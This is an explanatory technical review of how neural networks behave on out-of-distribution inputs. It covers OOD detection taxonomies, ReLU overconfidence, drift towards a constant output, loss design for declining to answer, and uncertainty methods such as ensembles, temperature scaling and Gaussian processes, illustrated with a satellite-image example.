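A correction fitted on held-out data is passive even if fitting it requires backpropagation, because the fitting ends before release. If engineers refit it every month on recent images, it becomes active. A system that falls back on an analyst to label a hazy image and send the label to the rescue team is passive, but it becomes active if the label is also used for retraining.

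#### Batch normalisation

Many neural networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which keep the network's internal values within a familiar range. For each internal value $x$, the layer computes

$$\hat{x} = \gamma\,\frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of that value over the training data. Training also fits $\gamma$ and $\beta$, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. All of these normally stay fixed after training. Some test-time methods that Liang and colleagues review replace $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ with the mean and variance of the current batch of new inputs, which requires no labels or backpropagation.

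Suppose an internal value had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 on clear satellite images, and haze raises the mean to 14 without changing the standard deviation. For simplicity, let $\gamma$ be 1 and $\beta$ be 0, and ignore $\epsilon$. With the training statistics, a value of 15 from a hazy image becomes (15 − 10)/2 = 2.5, which is unusually high. With statistics from a batch of hazy images, it becomes (15 − 14)/2 = 0.5, which is typical of what the later layers received in training.

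If the same image arrives in a mixed batch with a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 3, the result is 1 instead. Its label could therefore change because of the other images in the batch, so the method is active. In a batch of one, this single value would equal its own mean and always become 0. Liang and colleagues identify small batches as a weakness of the approach. Some methods mix the old statistics with the new:

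$$\bar{\mu} = (1-\rho)\,\mu_{\text{training}} + \rho\,\mu_{\text{batch}}$$

They treat the variance the same way. With $\rho$ at 0.5, the hazy batch has a mixed mean of 12, and the image's value becomes 1.5. Mixing reduces the influence of a strange batch, but the answer still depends on the batch.

#### Adaptation that leaves the model alone

LAME, another method in the survey by Liang and colleagues, leaves the network unchanged and adjusts its predicted labels so that inputs with similar internal representations get consistent labels. If a hazy image is ambiguous but its neighbours in the batch are clearly forest, their labels can help classify it. They can also shift the prediction for a lone lake image towards "forest", an effect that engineers would not have seen if they had tested the lake image by itself.

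Lu and colleagues describe similar methods for OOD detection, which they call "model-optimization-free". Some store test inputs in a memory bank and compare later inputs with them. Others train a small additional module to adjust the OOD score. Lu and colleagues say these methods are appealing because some security-sensitive systems do not allow changes to the original model. But the detector's decisions still change as it collects inputs, and freezing the classifier does not make those decisions easier to verify.

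The reverse case is a method that adapts the model's parameters to a single image and then restores them. If the procedure has no random steps, the same image always gets the same answer, so engineers can test the method much as they would a fixed model. It is still active, because it optimises the model after deployment and needs the computing power to do so. The two conditions conflict most in this case, and someone who cared only about verification could reasonably call the method passive.

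#### Prompts and retrieval

Examples in a large language model's prompt can change its answers without altering its parameters. Examples that engineers write before release are part of the tested system. But a system that adds recent inputs and their corrected answers to later prompts is, for verification purposes, learning from deployment. Earlier turns of the same conversation don't count as such learning, because they are part of the input.

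Retrieval systems look up documents and supply them to a model. If the archive is frozen, the documents depend only on the query, so repeating a query returns the same ones. Once people start adding documents, the answer to the same query can change from one day to the next. The operator may want this, since a frozen archive gets out of date, but must then maintain and test the archive as well as the model.

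### How other surveys divide the field

Researchers often study unfamiliar inputs under different names. Salehi (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, says that these topics share concepts but have developed independently. A survey of one topic can therefore leave out methods that a system designer would consider obvious alternatives.

Yang and colleagues divide the field by task instead of method. They distinguish five tasks by whether the system should detect covariate or semantic shift, whether the familiar data contain one class or several, whether the system must also classify familiar inputs, and whether all the observations are available at the start. Anomaly detection might flag a forest because cloud covers it (covariate shift) or a lake because its class is unfamiliar (semantic shift). Novelty detection would flag the lake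 without having to tell forest from pasture. Open set recognition has to flag the lake and tell forest from pasture, as does OOD detection in most classification work. Outlier detection searches an existing collection for images unlike the rest.

*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) restates this framework for models that connect images with text. The framework leaves open whether a system should refuse the cloudy forest. Designers normally want the model to label it correctly, but Yang and colleagues say that in high-risk work such as medical imaging, designers may prefer the model to reject anything that deviates from the training distribution. Calling an input "out-of-distribution" is therefore partly a decision about where the model may be used.

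Lu and colleagues first classify methods by what users can do to the model. "Training-driven" methods shape its training, while "training-agnostic" methods start from a finished model. They split the training-agnostic group into post hoc methods, which score each input separately, and test-time adaptive methods, which use information from other test inputs. This group includes both passive and active methods. Large pretrained models have their own category.

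Readers of Dymond could easily misunderstand Lu and colleagues' term "zero-shot OOD detection", which means that the detector has the names of the familiar classes but no training images of them. It might use the word "forest" to recognise forests and reject a lake, whereas zero-shot classification would try to name the lake.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) covers systems that can withhold an answer. It distinguishes ambiguity rejection, for inputs that could belong to several known classes, from novelty rejection, for inputs unlike the training data. It also considers how the part that rejects relates to the part that predicts, including integrated designs in which the two are inseparable at test time. For example, engineers might train a separate model of each class, then reject an image that fits two of the models or none.

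Liang and colleagues divide test-time adaptation by how the new data arrive. A system may go through the whole new dataset many times, adapt to each batch separately, or process a stream and keep what it has learned. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao, 2024) reviews more than 400 papers on test-time adaptation and describes it as combining the advantages of domain adaptation and domain generalisation. Domain generalisation is training that aims to make a model work in environments it has not seen.

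Each scheme classifies the same simple method differently. Suppose the satellite system sends an image to an analyst whenever its highest softmax probability falls below a fixed threshold.

| Survey | Where the fixed threshold belongs | Outside the survey's main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Dymond | Passive; uncertainty estimate; post hoc | Correct answers on shifted images of known classes, without retraining |
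| Yang and colleagues | OOD detection; classification-based; post hoc | Domain adaptation, domain generalisation and zero-shot classification |
| Lu and colleagues | Training-agnostic; post hoc; output-based | Naming the class of an OOD input |
| *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* | Reuse of the existing model | Adapting the model so that it can answer |
| *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* | A rejector that depends on the predictor | Adapting the model so that it can answer |
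| Liang and colleagues | Nowhere, because nothing adapts | Warnings from a model that stays fixed |

Dymond's scheme is unusual in treating a warning, a coarser answer and retraining as alternative ways to handle the same image. Its most important omission is domain generalisation, which he mentions only as an application of meta-learning. Liang and colleagues note that it operates only during training, so it is passive by the criterion above. It is also the obvious method to try for the cloudy forest, because zero-shot classification addresses missing classes and the other passive methods in his taxonomy give up some or all of the answer.

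His taxonomy also has no separate category for the rule that turns an uncertainty estimate into an action, although researchers who study rejection treat that rule as part of the design. It omits test-time adaptation too, but much of the work on that came after his survey.

### Dymond's later work on limited power

At the end of the survey, Dymond suggested combining uncertainty estimates with branched neural networks. These have several exits, so processing can stop after a few layers for an easy image and continue for a difficult one. His doctoral thesis, *Progressive Intelligence for Low-Power Devices* (2024), takes up this design for a different purpose. It studies systems that first make a low-confidence prediction with little computation, then improve it if the application requires it and enough power is available.

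A branched network might be useful on a survey drone, where it could make rougher predictions when the battery is low and better ones over an important area. Dymond puts the power of fixed-wing drones at about 20 watts to 60 kilowatts, and that of common machine learning hardware at roughly 60 to 500 watts. The classifier would add little to the power use of the largest drones, but on a small one it could use up much of the power needed for flight.

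*Relative Movement Quantisation for Lossless Network Compression*, a short account of the project hosted by the University of Southampton, reports that adding branches improved the separation of classes in earlier layers by up to about 30%, with little effect on later layers. The best results came from spacing the branches evenly, weighting them equally in training, and finally tuning the last layer.

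This is closer to the older engineering sense of graceful degradation, because the system loses accuracy gradually as a resource runs short. The thesis keeps some of the survey's ideas, with sections on epistemic uncertainty and label hierarchies. It also introduces an "early-exit reject", which discards some inputs before the network finishes processing them. A branched network with fixed exit rules is passive by the criterion above.

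However, saving power may conflict with caution about unfamiliar inputs. If an image leaves the network as soon as the network is confident enough, an unfamiliar image that produces a confident mistake at an early exit will receive less processing than a familiar but difficult one. The extra layers would help only with images whose early predictions were uncertain.

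## What a network outputs far from its training data

A classifier with no warning system still gives a confidence for every image. If that confidence reliably fell on unfamiliar images, engineers could set a threshold before release and might need little else. The findings on this seem contradictory at first: a proof shows that many networks become almost completely confident far from their training data, but in some experiments outputs drifted towards a cautious average.

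### Confidence along a ray

Many classifiers use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A network made of ReLUs and weighted sums is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a straight-line function of the input.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, track the output of such a network as an input $x$ is multiplied by a growing number $\alpha$, which moves it along a ray. The network's linear regions are convex, so the ray can't return to a region it has left. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually stays in one. From then on, each logit equals a slope times $\alpha$ plus a constant. The logit with the largest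 slope eventually exceeds the others, and its lead grows linearly with distance.

Suppose only two classes matter and their logits differ by 1. Softmax gives the leading class a confidence of $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 0.73. If we ignore the constants, the gap ten times further along the ray is 10 and the confidence is above 0.9999, although the answer is no more likely to be right. For almost every starting input, confidence approaches 1 as $\alpha$ grows. The proof assumes that the classes have different slopes in the last region, and Hein and colleagues think a normally trained network would hardly ever violate this assumption.

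Temperature scaling only moves the problem further from the training data. Dividing the logits by 5 reduces the gap of 10 to 2 and the confidence to 0.88, but five times further out the gap is 10 again. The result also depends on the architecture. Hein and colleagues analyse radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of bumps centred on the training examples. Far from every example, all the bumps approach zero, so the classes get nearly equal probabilities.

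Images can't move along a ray forever, because pixel values have a maximum. To find out how far an image had to move, Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise until the classifier was 99.9% confident. The median multiplier was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and 8.1 for one that sorts small photographs into ten classes (CIFAR-10). After they moved the results back into the valid range of pixel values, the classifier was still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images. These images were odd, however, because multiplying uniform noise by 8.1 pushes about 88% of the values past the maximum and leaves most of the picture saturated.

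The same paper reports average confidence on less contrived inputs:

| Test images | Digit classifier | Photograph classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar kind | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Another dataset (clothing; house numbers) | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Smoothed noise | 0.46 | 0.83 |
| Noise optimised to raise confidence | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Confidence fell on unfamiliar images unless someone had searched for noise that would raise it. With ten classes it could have fallen as low as 0.1, but it stayed well above that.

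### Predicting numbers

Softmax keeps a classifier's probabilities between 0 and 1, but a network that predicts a quantity, such as a price or a voltage, may have no such limit. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) fitted small networks to $f(x) = x^2$ for $x$ from −3 to 3. Past 3, a ReLU network roughly continues the straight line $6x - 9$. At $x = 6$ that line gives 27 instead of 36, and the error keeps growing as $x$ increases.

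Networks with other activation functions failed differently. One with sigmoid units, whose outputs have upper and lower limits, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Another used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models, and predicted about 1,100 at $x = 200$, where the answer is 40,000. A ReLU network's straight-line extrapolation can continue the function $|x|$ almost perfectly, because that function is made of straight lines.

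In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) studied layer normalisation, a common component that interrupts this growth. It rescales the values in a layer, separately for each input, to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The values (2, 4, 6) and (20, 40, 60) both become about (−1.22, 0, 1.22), so multiplying them by ten has no effect on the layers that follow.

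Ziomek and colleagues prove that if an infinitely wide network has one layer-normalisation layer and is trained until it converges, its expected output stays within a fixed bound for every input. The result depends on how training proceeds, because they also show that a network with layer normalisation can fit the training data perfectly and still have unbounded outputs.

In one experiment, networks trained on smaller proteins predicted a structural measurement for larger ones. Networks with layer normalisation explained about 50% of the variation among the large proteins, compared with 31% for networks without it, although all of them performed about equally well on small proteins. A bound on a network's outputs doesn't make them correct, and it may not make a classifier cautious either. If the largest possible gap between two logits is 10, confidence can still exceed 0.9999.

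### Drift towards the best blind guess

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a different pattern in networks with high-dimensional inputs, such as images and text. As inputs became less familiar, the outputs tended to move towards one constant value. This was often close to the optimal constant solution, the best prediction available to someone who can't see the input:

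$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(f, y_i)$$

The constant that a network's output tends towards far from its training data depends on the loss $\ell$. For an ordinary classifier, the constant is the mix of labels in the training data, so if half the training images show forest, the classifier gives forest a probability of 0.5. For a model that predicts a number and minimises squared error, it is the average training answer, with no indication of doubt. If the model also predicts a spread, the constant is the same average with a wide spread.

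Kang and colleagues trained models on eight datasets of photographs, faces, skin images and product reviews. The shifted inputs, which differed from the training data, included corrupted photographs, sketches of familiar objects, unfamiliar subtypes of familiar animals and skin images from patients in other countries. To compare such different shifts, they trained a simple second model, a discriminator, to tell the training inputs from the shifted ones. The OOD score is the average probability the discriminator assigned to shifted inputs being shifted. A score of 0.5 means the discriminator could not tell the two sets apart, and 1 means it separated them perfectly.

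As the score rose, outputs moved closer to the optimal constant solution. This held for all three losses, for convolutional networks (a standard design for images) and for a transformer that processed the reviews. Models that predicted a spread gave wider spreads as the shift grew, which fits a drift towards the constant rather than a general shrinkage of the outputs.

The score measures how easily a model can distinguish two datasets, which doesn't always match how hard the new one is to classify. A test set of only ordinary river images would be easy to distinguish from the full satellite training set, yet the classifier might label it very well. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen. In the review experiment, they kept only the shifted reviews that the model misclassified, to amplify the shift. Classifiers are often less confident when they are wrong, even on familiar inputs,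 so this selection could have produced some of the drift.

### Why the input loses its influence

A typical layer multiplies its incoming values, called features, by a matrix of weights and adds fixed numbers called biases. Kang and colleagues found that the weights responded strongly to only a few directions in the space of features. Familiar images produced features that lay largely along those directions. Unfamiliar images produced features that pointed partly in other directions, so multiplying them by the weights gave smaller values, and this shrinkage built up from layer to layer. Near the end of the network, the biases mostly determined the output for unfamiliar images.

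This might be common partly because the features have many dimensions. In 100 dimensions, a random vector typically has only about a tenth of its length along any given direction. Features that change independently of the weights will therefore probably miss most of what the next layer responds to.

Kang and colleagues also calculated what the final layers would output if the contribution from the input were zero. The result closely matched the optimal constant solution. They saw similar trends in a larger network for ImageNet photographs, and in smaller networks with layer normalisation, batch normalisation or neither.

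Kang and colleagues' theory covers a simpler case, two-class ReLU networks without biases in the hidden layers. Training such networks by gradient descent with tiny steps tends to produce weight matrices of low rank, which respond to few directions. In sufficiently deep and wide networks, each matrix responds almost entirely to one direction. If the features at any layer have only a small component in that direction, the final output must be small. The theorem doesn't prove that unfamiliar inputs will produce such features, but Kang and colleagues hypothesise that they do, and their measurements support this.

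The theory also doesn't establish whether the remaining constant is the best guess one could make without seeing the input. With a bias added to the last layer, the constant depends only on the labels of the training examples nearest the boundary between the classes. It matches the best guess if those examples have the same mix of labels as the whole training set.

The later paper *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) bases its method on the observation that OOD inputs tend to have features closer to zero than familiar inputs do, even in classifiers with ordinary training. This is evidence for shrinking features, but not for the claim about biases.

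Kang and colleagues also found exceptions. They altered digit images with an adversarial method, which changes pixels in whatever direction most increases the classifier's error. The features grew, and the outputs moved away from the constant. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs behaved as expected when the researchers blurred the images, but predicted higher ages when they added speckled noise. They suggest that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. The mechanism also depends on features that respond to the shift, and Lehmann and colleagues found satellite models whose internal representations were rigid.

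### How both results can be true

A small calculation can reproduce both patterns. Suppose the satellite classifier's training images are 50% forest, 30% pasture and 20% river, and its final-layer biases are the logarithms of those shares. For one forest image, the features add 4, 0 and −1 to the forest, pasture and river logits. The next table shows the effect of multiplying only these contributions.

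| Multiplier | Forest | Pasture | River |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | above 0.9999 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The features' contribution to the output eventually grows along the rays that Hein and colleagues studied, whereas it mostly shrank under the shifts that Kang and colleagues studied. Hein and colleagues' theorem describes what happens as inputs grow without bound. Kang and colleagues' theory limits the length of the inputs, which excludes such rays. Their experiments report averages over whole datasets, so some individual predictions may still be confident mistakes.

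Both kinds of departure could affect a satellite system. Suppose a software update starts delivering pixel values from 0 to 255 to a classifier that expects values from 0 to 1. This multiplies every image by 255, which might make a ReLU network extremely confident. A range check would catch this fault. Haze changes the pattern of the pixel values, which may shrink the classifier's features, but a range check would not detect it because the values stay within range.

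Rocha and colleagues also try to reconcile the findings. They restrict their claim about diverging outputs to networks that predict unbounded quantities without normalisation, noting that softmax probabilities cannot diverge. This works for numerical predictions but doesn't settle the matter for classifiers, since a probability can approach 1 without diverging. Ziomek and colleagues point out instead that in high dimensions most pairs of training inputs are nearly at right angles, so the condition that guarantees runaway outputs in their proof is unlikely to hold.

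A drift towards the constant can also be too small to help. On house numbers, the average confidence of Hein and colleagues' photograph classifier fell from its usual 0.95 to 0.80, less than a fifth of the way to the 0.1 that complete reversion would give. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar photographs would also have accepted 78% of the house numbers.

Even complete reversion may be hard to notice. For example, an age estimator that outputs the average training age for every unfamiliar photograph gives a believable answer each time. Rocha and colleagues argue that this can be more dangerous than an obviously extreme prediction, because people are less likely to suspect an error.

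The constant is also the best guess only if the new data has the same mix of answers as the training data. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) analyses models for tables of data and shows that, under certain assumptions, their predictions converge to a constant distribution under extreme shift. To connect a fall in confidence with a fall in accuracy, it assumes that the model's confidence in that constant answer matches how often it is correct in the new data. If the satellite moved to a region with no forest, a default of 50% forest would be badly overconfident.

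### Choosing the default through the loss

Since the optimal constant solution depends on the loss, designers can try to choose one whose constant is a safe action. Kang and colleagues did this with the ten equally common classes of CIFAR-10. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4 and declining scored 0, as in the earlier comparison of models A and B. A blind guess is worth

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$$

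so declining is the best action for anyone who can't see the image.

One system used a network trained to predict the reward for each of 11 actions, which were choosing one of ten image classes or declining to answer, and took the action with the highest prediction. The network's optimal constant solution, the best single output it could give if it ignored its input, is −3.5 for every class and 0 for declining, so the system declines when the network reverts to it. An ordinary classifier trained on the same images has a constant of 0.1 for every class. Declining is never the correct label in its training data, so reverting to this constant does not lead it to decline.

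The reward predictor doesn't have to revert completely before it declines. Suppose it normally expects 0.9 points from its best answer. If all its predictions move a share $t$ of the way towards the constant, the expected reward becomes

$$0.9(1-t) - 3.5t$$

This falls below zero once $t$ exceeds about 0.2. A costly mistake therefore makes the system sensitive to a fairly small drift.

Kang and colleagues compared the two approaches on CIFAR-10 and three other image datasets. Both approaches earned similar rewards on familiar inputs. As the shift grew, the reward predictor declined to answer more often, while the classifier almost never did, and the reward predictor's advantage widened. The researchers also built an oracle by calibrating a classifier on the shifted data and then choosing the best threshold. The reward predictor's performance was closer to the oracle's than to the ordinary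 classifier's.

This shows that the choice of loss can change behaviour under shift, but the ordinary classifier was a weak baseline because it had no rule for declining to answer. The experiment would have shown how much the new loss adds if it had compared the reward predictor with a classifier that used the 0.8 threshold calculated earlier for these scores, without calibration on shifted data. Kang and colleagues say their method is probably not the best available for selective classification.

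The safe default also depends on the classes being reasonably balanced. If 90% of the training images showed forest, always answering "forest" would earn an average of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 points. The optimal constant solution would then be to label everything "forest", including the lake. Designers could change the rewards or rebalance the training data, or they could specify the fallback distribution explicitly, as *TrustMix* (Ziomek, Osborne and Teh, 2026) does.

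Hein and colleagues shaped the default more directly by adding noise images to the training data and penalising confident predictions on them. In the version that also searched for the noise that produced the most confident predictions, the photograph classifier's confidence fell to 0.10 on ordinary noise and from 0.80 to 0.26 on house numbers, with no loss of accuracy on familiar images. Confidence did not fall on the unfamiliar images that most resembled the training data. It stayed at 0.76 on CIFAR-100, a set of similar photographs with other classes.

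### Unfamiliar questions to language models

Developers usually pretrain a language model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it on a smaller set of example questions and responses. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that the model's default response to unfamiliar questions comes from the fine-tuning examples that require facts it did not learn in pretraining. The model can't work out the right responses to these examples, but it can reduce its loss by learning what such responses usually look like. When it later receives an unfamiliar question, it tends to produce the same sort of response.

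They tested this on Llama 2 7B. They rated a question as unfamiliar if the pretrained model did badly on it after seeing a few examples in its prompt. In one test with four-option questions, they fine-tuned one model on unfamiliar examples whose labels were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. For a second model, they labelled the unfamiliar examples only B or C. Both models favoured the right answer on familiar questions. As questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four options, and the second's approached half B and half C.

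They also changed the labels of unfamiliar trivia questions to "I don't know". The resulting model gave that response more often as questions became less familiar, while a model trained on the true answers gave wrong answers more often. When they assigned the same share of "I don't know" labels without regard to familiarity, the model was no more likely to decline unfamiliar questions than familiar ones.

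Rewards had a similar effect. In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. With four options, a random guess scores an average of 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points. The model increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions when declining also scored −3, but increasingly declined when it scored 0.

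Nobody can check every statement in longer texts, such as biographies, during training, so developers often use a second model, called a reward model, to score them. A reward model can also make mistakes on unfamiliar material, and if it overrates false statements, training will encourage more of them. Kang and colleagues therefore built a "conservative" reward model from texts that Llama 2 7B had generated itself. When Llama wrote about subjects it had not learned about, its texts contained many errors and received low scores, so the reward model came to give low scores by default on unfamiliar subjects.

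| Training method | True statements in biographies | True statements in plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 47% | 45% |
| Standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The model trained with the conservative reward model produced at least as many true statements as the one trained with ordinary fine-tuning, and far fewer false ones, so its percentages weren't higher just because it wrote less.

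These experiments fine-tuned one small model for narrow tasks, so they are limited evidence about the much larger general-purpose models that companies now offer. Kang and colleagues also say that their account describes entirely unfamiliar questions, while many real questions are only partly unfamiliar. For instance, a model may have learned a minor politician's party and country but not her date of birth. A good response would give her party and country and omit the date, but a single default for unfamiliar questions does not explain how a model would separate the facts it has learned from those it has not.

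## Whether uncertainty estimates hold up under shift

An ordinary network's confidence may or may not fall on unfamiliar inputs, so researchers have developed passive methods designed to estimate uncertainty. Temperature scaling corrects the output of a trained model, while Bayesian networks and ensembles compare several versions of a model. Dirichlet-based networks estimate how much evidence there is for each class, and Gaussian-process heads base their uncertainty on how far an input is from the training examples.

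### Temperature scaling

If temperature scaling divides the logits 4, 1 and 0 for forest, pasture and river by a constant $T$ of 2, they become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the probability of forest falls from 0.94 to 0.74. The top answer stays the same, because dividing by a positive number keeps the logits in order. Engineers choose $T$ using $n$ labelled images that were not in the training set:

$$T^* = \arg\min_{T>0}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\, \mathrm{softmax}(z_i/T)_{y_i}$$

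Here $z_i$ is the set of logits for image $i$ and $y_i$ is its correct class. The logarithm penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so an overconfident model gets a $T$ above 1.

This works well on familiar images. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* reports that it cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of a standard image network on CIFAR-10 from 4.16% to 1.14%.

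But temperature scaling doesn't adjust $T$ when the data shifts. Suppose a two-class model has a gap of 2.94 between its logits on every image, which gives a confidence of 0.95, and it is right on 95% of clear images. If haze leaves the gap unchanged but lowers accuracy to 60%, $T$ would have to be about seven times larger to restore calibration. Engineers can't find that value without labelled hazy images, and using it would also lower confidence on clear images to 0.60. With two classes, changing $T$ doesn't change which images have the lowest confidence, so it can't help a system choose which ones to decline.

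### Bayesian networks and dropout

A Bayesian neural network starts with a prior distribution over its parameters $\theta$ and uses the training data $D$ to turn it into a posterior distribution, which favours settings that fit the data. To make a prediction, it averages over the posterior, in practice by drawing $M$ settings at random:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, \theta_m)$$

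If the posterior includes some parameter settings that recognise forest by colour and others that recognise it by texture, their predictions will differ on hazy images. Averaging them should therefore give a less confident prediction.

Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a large network. Variational inference replaces it with a simpler distribution, often an independent bell curve for each parameter, and fits that distribution to the posterior as closely as possible. The fitted distribution tends to cover small variations on one solution. If that solution relies on colour, nearly every network sampled from the distribution will too, and the sampled networks will make similar predictions on hazy images even when those predictions are wrong.

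Monte Carlo dropout is easier to apply because it needs only a network trained with dropout, a technique that switches off random units at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout keeps switching off units at prediction time, runs the same image through the network many times and averages the results. However, how much the results vary depends partly on the dropout rate that engineers chose, and every run uses some part of the same trained network.

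### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble averages the probabilities from several networks, each trained separately from a different random starting point. Separate training can produce quite different solutions, so these networks are more likely to disagree on hazy inputs than small variations on one network are.

The entropy of the average prediction $\bar{p}$ splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + \text{disagreement}$$

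Researchers usually interpret the members' average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and their disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. The next table shows the calculation for two members choosing between forest and pasture.

| Probability of forest from each member | Total entropy | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
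| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

The average prediction is 0.5 in both of the top two rows, but the members disagree only in the row where they gave 0.9 and 0.1. If both members give 0.9, they may both be right, or they may share a mistake. Members of an ensemble usually have the same training data and design, so shared mistakes are common. For example, none of them has a class for lakes, so all of them might confidently label a lake "river".

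### Dirichlet-based networks

An ensemble needs several runs per image, but Dirichlet-based networks try to get similar information from one. They output a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. Dymond reproduces a diagram that shows this distribution on a triangle with one class at each corner. The distribution gathers near a corner when the prediction is confident and in the centre when the image is familiar but ambiguous. It should spread over the whole triangle when the image is unfamiliar.

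In an evidential network, the best-known type, the network gives each class $k$ an amount of evidence $e_k$, which can't be negative. The probabilities and the uncertainty $u$ are then

$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad S = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}$$

| Evidence for forest, pasture, river | Probabilities | $u$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.0 |
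| 9, 9, 9 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.1 |
| 27, 0, 0 | 0.93, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.1 |

The network's uncertainty, $u$, is highest when it has no evidence for any class. If it has plenty of evidence spread equally across the classes, the probabilities are the same as with no evidence but $u$ is low, which would suit a familiar but ambiguous image.

The training loss rewards evidence for the correct class. A further term, described in *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026), pushes the total evidence towards zero on examples that the network misclassifies. This is meant to teach the network to produce evidence only when it finds patterns it saw in training. But the term acts only on training images, and the evidence is a simple function of the logits. *probly* (2026), for instance, uses the exponential of each logit. If an image moves along one of the rays that Hein and colleagues studied and its largest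 logit keeps growing, the evidence grows too, and $u$ approaches zero.

Posterior networks, which Dymond also covers, tie the evidence more closely to the data. They convert each image into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, and estimate how densely each class's training examples lie around it. The evidence is this density multiplied by the number of examples. The density is close to zero far from all the examples, so $u$ approaches 1. This fails if a lake's embedding lands among those of rivers, where the density is high.

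### Distance-aware heads

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, in which a formula called a kernel determines how closely the function's values at two points are related. A common choice is

$$k(x, x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x' \rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

where $\ell$ sets the scale of distance. Suppose the function's value has a variance of 1 before any data arrive, and someone then observes it exactly at one point. The remaining variance at another point is $1 - k^2$. That is 0.22 at a distance of half of $\ell$, 0.63 at $\ell$ and more than 0.999 at three times $\ell$. Far from the data, the prediction therefore returns to the prior, a property that Ziomek and colleagues use in *TrustMix* as a model for their own fallback.

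Distances between raw pixels are a poor guide to what an image shows, so designers usually attach the Gaussian process to the end of a neural network and measure distances between the network's embeddings. This brings back the earlier problem, in which a network can embed a lake among rivers. SNGP, DUE and DUQ are networks designed to keep distances between embeddings informative. Ziomek and colleagues note that such methods typically require engineers to modify or retrain the base model. That still counts as passive if it happens before release, but it doesn't help with a model someone else has already trained.

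### Tests of whole networks

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran what they believed was the first large comparison of these methods under distribution shift. They tested temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference, ensembles of ten networks, and versions that applied dropout or variational inference only to the last layer. The data included handwritten digits rotated or moved sideways, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs with 16 types of corruption at five levels, newsgroup posts, and 37 million records of online advertisements in which they replaced categories at random.

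Accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty estimates fell for every method as the shift increased. Good calibration on familiar data usually did not carry over to shifted data. Temperature scaling gave a low expected calibration error (ECE) at small shifts, but the error rose substantially at larger ones. On the advertisement data, temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score under shift than no correction.

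Ensembles did best on most measures, and five members gave most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not have the same effect, so the gain didn't come from size alone. In the newsgroup test, only ensembles had consistently higher entropy on posts from unfamiliar groups. Variational inference was the most robust method on digits, but the researchers struggled to make it work on larger datasets and other designs.

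Methods that changed only the last layer did poorly on the corrupted photographs. Last-layer dropout and last-layer variational inference were worse than an ordinary network, and a last-layer Gaussian process did not beat them. This makes sense if the problem starts in earlier layers, because the last layer can only respond to differences that remain in the embedding it receives.

The photographs in that study had artificial corruptions. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) tested 420 models on eight tasks with more realistic shifts, such as new hospital scanners, staining methods and locations. Ensembles of only three networks were better calibrated than single networks. Classifiers fine-tuned from foundation models, which are large models trained on broad collections of data, were also better calibrated. Ensembles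 of these fine-tuned classifiers were the best calibrated.

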